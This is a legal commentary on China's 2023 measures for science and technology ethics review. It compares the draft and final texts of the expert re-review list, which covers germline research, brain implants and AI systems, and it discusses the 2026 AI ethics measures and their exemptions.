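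3. basic research that changes the genetic material in the nucleus, or the "laws of genetics", of human germ cells (eggs, sperm and the cells that produce them), fertilised eggs or embryos that have not yet implanted in the womb
4. clinical studies of invasive brain-computer interfaces, which doctors place inside the body, to treat neurological or psychiatric illness
5. developing human-machine "fusion" systems that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health
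6. developing algorithms, apps and systems that can mobilise public opinion and guide social attitudes
7. developing highly autonomous decision systems for settings with risks to safety or health.

Some entries are narrower than they look. The second requires growing an animal, so it does not cover a laboratory that adds human stem cells to a pig embryo and destroys the embryo after a few days. The fourth covers only treatment, so it excludes an implant meant to sharpen a healthy person's memory, though such an implant might count as human-machine fusion under the fifth.

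In both versions, the ethics committee decides whether a project is on the list (draft Article 6, final Article 5). A company's own committee therefore decides whether outsiders will check the company's work. Neither version requires the committee to consult the supervising authority in doubtful cases.

### "Laws of genetics"

Only the germ-cell entry changed. In the English draft that AGORA reproduces, it covers basic research that alters genetic material in the cell nucleus. The official Chinese text of the final version adds 或遗传规律, which CSET translates as "or the laws of genetics". "Patterns of inheritance" would be clearer, because research cannot change the laws of genetics. 顾 and colleagues reproduced the new entry in October 2023 without comment, and there is no known official explanation for the change.

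The addition probably matters most for techniques that don't change nuclear DNA. One is mitochondrial replacement, in which researchers move the nucleus of one woman's egg into a donor's egg to avoid passing on faulty mitochondria, which produce a cell's energy and carry a little DNA of their own. The resulting embryo inherits DNA from three people.

Epigenetic editing is another candidate. It changes the chemical marks that switch genes on and off without rewriting the DNA sequence, and some of those marks might pass to the next generation. A gene drive, which makes a gene pass to nearly all offspring instead of about half, fits the new wording best, but the draft already covered it because building one means altering nuclear DNA.

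These examples are inferences from the wording. The Chinese text also allows a narrower reading, in which "nuclear" describes both the genetic material and the patterns of inheritance. Under that reading, mitochondrial replacement might stay off the list.

Later guidance helps explain why the entry mentions only basic research. *人类基因组编辑研究伦理指引* (2024), by the national ethics commission's subcommittee on medicine, forbids using edited germ cells, fertilised eggs or embryos to start a pregnancy. It also rules out clinical studies of germline editing for now. It defines germline editing as a change to DNA, so it doesn't clarify what else the new phrase covers.

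### Who controls the list

Draft Article 31 described a list of "high-risk" activities, while final Article 25 describes a list of activities "requiring expert re-review" (需要开展专家复核). The Chinese wording itself changed, not just the translation, because 顾 and colleagues used the Chinese for "ethically high-risk" (伦理高风险) when they described the draft in April.

Dropping the "high-risk" label makes little difference, since both versions apply the list to emerging research that may bring significant ethical risks. But the February 2023 health measures refer to a national list of high-risk activities, and hospitals now have to infer that this is the list. Geopolitechs was still calling it a high-risk list in 2026.

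The draft required the list to be published "in an appropriate form" but did not specify who would publish it. The final text makes the science ministry responsible for this.

The draft's appendix tied changes in the list to developments in scientific and technological innovation, while the final text ties them to "work requirements" (工作需要). This gives officials more discretion. They could add an entry after a scandal that involved no new technology, or remove one because provinces could not find enough experts. Neither version sets a timetable for updates. The ministry must consult the national ethics commission on important matters (final Article 40), which probably include changes to the list, although the article doesn't mention them.

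### The expert panel

The institution applies to its provincial authority or to the national ministry for its field, which convenes the panel (draft Articles 32–34, final Articles 26–28). The panel needs at least five members in total, so three scientists, an ethicist and a lawyer would be enough. In the Chinese, "不少于5人" ("no fewer than five people") comes at the end of the sentence and covers everyone. CSET's translation of the final text has "no fewer than five peer experts" as well as experts in areas such as ethics and law, which suggests a panel of at least six or seven. CSET translated the draft in almost the same words, so this is probably a translation problem in both versions and not a change between them.

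Article 34 of the draft barred ethics committee members from re-reviewing projects undertaken by their own employer, but Article 28 of the final text bars them from re-reviewing projects their own committee has reviewed.

Under the draft, a law professor who sat on a company's committee as an outside member could have approved its project and then joined the panel that checked the approval, because the professor worked for a university. The final text prevents this. But a large university may have several committees, and a member of one could now re-review a project that another had approved. The specific bar does not prevent that, though the duty to declare a direct interest might.

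The panel mainly checks whether the committee's opinion complies with the law and ethical requirements, and whether it assesses the risks and safeguards fully and reasonably, taking into account the needs of technological development and China's actual circumstances. These standards did not change (draft Article 35, final Article 29). They give the panel a reason to overrule a committee that was too cautious or careless, although the panel reviews a project only after the committee has approved it.

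The panel must either agree or disagree, and its opinion needs the support of two-thirds of all its members. A panel of five therefore needs four votes, even if one expert is absent. Read literally, the rule applies to refusals as well as approvals, so a three-to-two split in either direction would produce no valid opinion. Neither version includes a procedure for resolving such a split.

The ethics committee makes the final decision "based on" the panel's opinion (final Article 32). It cannot realistically ignore a refusal, because starting listed research without passing the re-review is an offence. A rejected applicant has no clear way to appeal the panel's opinion, because appeals go back to the ethics committee.

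### From application to follow-up

Suppose a company wants to develop driverless delivery vans. Its ethics committee accepts the application on 1 March, the company applies for re-review on 1 April, and the committee takes a week to make its final decision. The limits in the final text would apply as follows:

| Step | Limit | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Committee's first review | Generally 30 days from acceptance | 31 March |
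| Application for re-review | None | 1 April |
| Authority returns the panel's opinion | Generally 30 days from receiving the application | 1 May |
| Committee's final decision | None of its own | 8 May |
| Registration on the national platform | 30 days from approval | 7 June |
| First follow-up review | Generally within six months | 8 November |

The company would wait a little over two months before starting. It could begin work before registering, because it has to register only after approval. Both versions set the same time limits for the steps up to approval, except that under the final text both reviews should be finished within 72 hours in an emergency.

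The first limit in the table involves some interpretation. Article 17 gives the committee about 30 days to make its "review decision", but for listed research the committee decides only after the panel has reported. Read literally, the article requires both reviews to fit into that time unless the committee grants an extension, so it makes more sense to apply the limit to the preliminary review.

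The registration must include the research plan and the results of both reviews. The institution must also report on the progress of its listed projects by 31 March each year. The supervising authority therefore learns much more about projects that a committee has placed on the list than about those it has wrongly left off.

The written requirement for follow-up reviews became stricter, as it did for ordinary projects. Draft Article 39 required at least two follow-up reviews a year, which a committee could have held close together. Final Article 33 generally requires them to be no more than six months apart.

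The final text is again looser when a project's risks change significantly. If tests showed that the vans often failed to notice cyclists, both versions would require a new ethics review and a new expert re-review, but only the draft would halt the tests until the project passed both reviews.

### When a state approval replaces the panel

Listed research can skip the expert review if it already needs state approval or comes under similar regulation, and if the regulator checks compliance with ethical requirements (draft Article 40, final Article 34). The ethics committee must still review the research.

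顾 and colleagues think the exemption may cover clinical trials that need official approval. They also mention the collection, storage and international use of human genetic resources. They read the draft the same way in April, but their October commentary adds a warning that these activities must still meet ethical requirements, which the authorities would check during approval. They leave the exact scope to be settled in practice.

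This reading fits the text well. A clinical study of a brain implant could qualify if the regulator that approves the study also examines its ethics. A permit that covered only the device's electrical safety would not be enough. The article does not specify who decides whether a permit is enough, so a careful company would ask the supervising authority before skipping the panel.

### How far the AI entries reach

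The three entries on AI and human-machine systems stayed the same. In its 2023 newsletter, Concordia AI found the exact meaning of some of them unclear and thought the entry on autonomous decisions could cover a broad category of AI systems.

The Chinese wording supports this concern. It has "etc." (等) after the risks to safety and personal health, which CSET's English translation omits, so other dangers might count too. Concordia AI's summary refers to systems that "pose risks", but the Chinese refers to settings that involve risk. Software that brakes a lorry to avoid a crash works in a risky setting even though it makes the road safer. The main limit on the entry's scope is the phrase "highly autonomous", which neither version defines. The entry probably covers a program that adjusts a ventilator by itself, but not one that suggests a dose to a doctor.

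CSET's English translation of the entry on public opinion is broader than the Chinese. It covers systems that can mobilise public opinion "or" channel social awareness, but the Chinese joins the two abilities with 和, "and". A developer could argue that the entry excludes a petition app because it mobilises people without guiding what they think, though an authority might not accept such a fine distinction. CSET's introduction also refers to models that can "manipulate" public opinion, but the Chinese verbs mean "mobilise" and "guide" and don't imply deceit, so an app that ranks accurate news stories could be covered.

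The entry on human-machine fusion is the hardest to apply. It clearly covers a powered limb that responds to nerve signals. A companion chatbot can strongly affect its users' emotions, but it is doubtful whether talking to one on a phone counts as "fusion".

Concordia AI also noted that a review during research and development is unusual among Chinese regulations. This is true of AI but not of medicine, where hospitals already reviewed studies before they began. All three entries refer to development (研发), so the duty arises well before a product reaches the public. An early review can prevent harm, but a company may not yet know what its system will be able to do. For example, a team training a general-purpose language model would have to guess whether the finished model could sway public opinion. Concordia AI concluded that the review system's significance would depend on how strictly the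 authorities enforced it.

### The AI ethics measures of 2025 and 2026

The industry ministry published draft ethics measures specifically for AI in August 2025, translated into English in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026). The ministry and nine other bodies issued the final version in spring 2026. Its annex contains the three AI entries from the 2023 list. English translations vary, but the Chinese wording in the ministry's explanation, *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), is identical to the 2023 wording, so the doubts about "highly autonomous" and "fusion" remain.

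The start date is less clear than in 2023. The measures took effect on the day of issuance, and Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of technology policy, dates their adoption to 20 March. Xinhua did not report them until 3 April. If 20 March was the day of issuance, the measures applied to companies about two weeks before Xinhua's report.

Article 22 of the new measures specifies where an institution applies for re-review. State-owned companies under the central government apply to the relevant national ministry, as do universities, research institutes and hospitals directly under central bodies. All other institutions apply to the provincial authority. Even a private AI company with hundreds of millions of users across China would therefore apply to its provincial authority, and two provinces could reach different decisions on similar systems.

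The province or ministry may hand the work to a service centre, a specialised body that also reviews projects for institutions without a capable committee of their own. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) describes the final measures as largely in line with the draft and picks out changes on two subjects:

- The draft required only institutions that met the necessary conditions to form an AI ethics committee, and the final version removes this qualification.
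- The final version confirms that service centres can carry out expert re-reviews as well as first reviews, but a centre cannot do both for the same project.

The first change is smaller than it looks, because Article 9 of the new measures refers back to the 2023 rule on committees, which doesn't define its "sensitive" areas. The main novelty in the second change is the ban on doing both, since the draft already let authorities entrust re-reviews to service centres (Article 23). The ban leaves a gap, because service centres also sell advice and training, and Article 11 doesn't stop a centre from advising a company on its application and later re-reviewing the same project.

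Concordia AI reports that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, plans to help write the supporting standards and is considering setting up its own service centre. The academy could then end up applying standards it helped write, which could make its independence a problem in practice.

Under Article 26, the exemption from expert review now also covers AI projects that already need registration, filing or approval under the rules on recommendation algorithms, AI-generated media or generative AI services, provided that those procedures include a check of compliance with ethical requirements. In its explanation, the ministry presents this as a way to reduce the burden on companies.

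The exemption could remove much of the public-opinion entry's effect, because many systems that influence opinion come under the same filing rules. Whether it does depends on what the officials who handle the filings examine. If they only confirm that a company has an ethics committee, nobody outside the company has assessed the ethics of the particular algorithm, and the exemption should not apply. Geopolitechs writes that companies must submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm, but the measures it translates contain no such requirement.

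### Revisions and published cases

There is no known revision of the 2023 list, though the evidence is limited. ShanghaiTech University's list of ethics rules, dated 6 July 2026, still includes the 2023 measures, but it might not show a change to the appendix alone.

The AI entries now appear on two lists. The science ministry publishes the general list, while the industry and science ministries publish the AI list together with other departments. If an entry came off the AI list but stayed on the general one, a company could argue that the AI list prevails because it is the more specific rule. An authority could reply that the general measures still govern anything the AI measures leave out.

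No expert re-review is known to have become public. Some may still have taken place, because neither the 2023 text nor the 2026 measures require panels or authorities to publish their opinions. Institutions must register the results on the national platform, but the rules don't give the public a right to see them.
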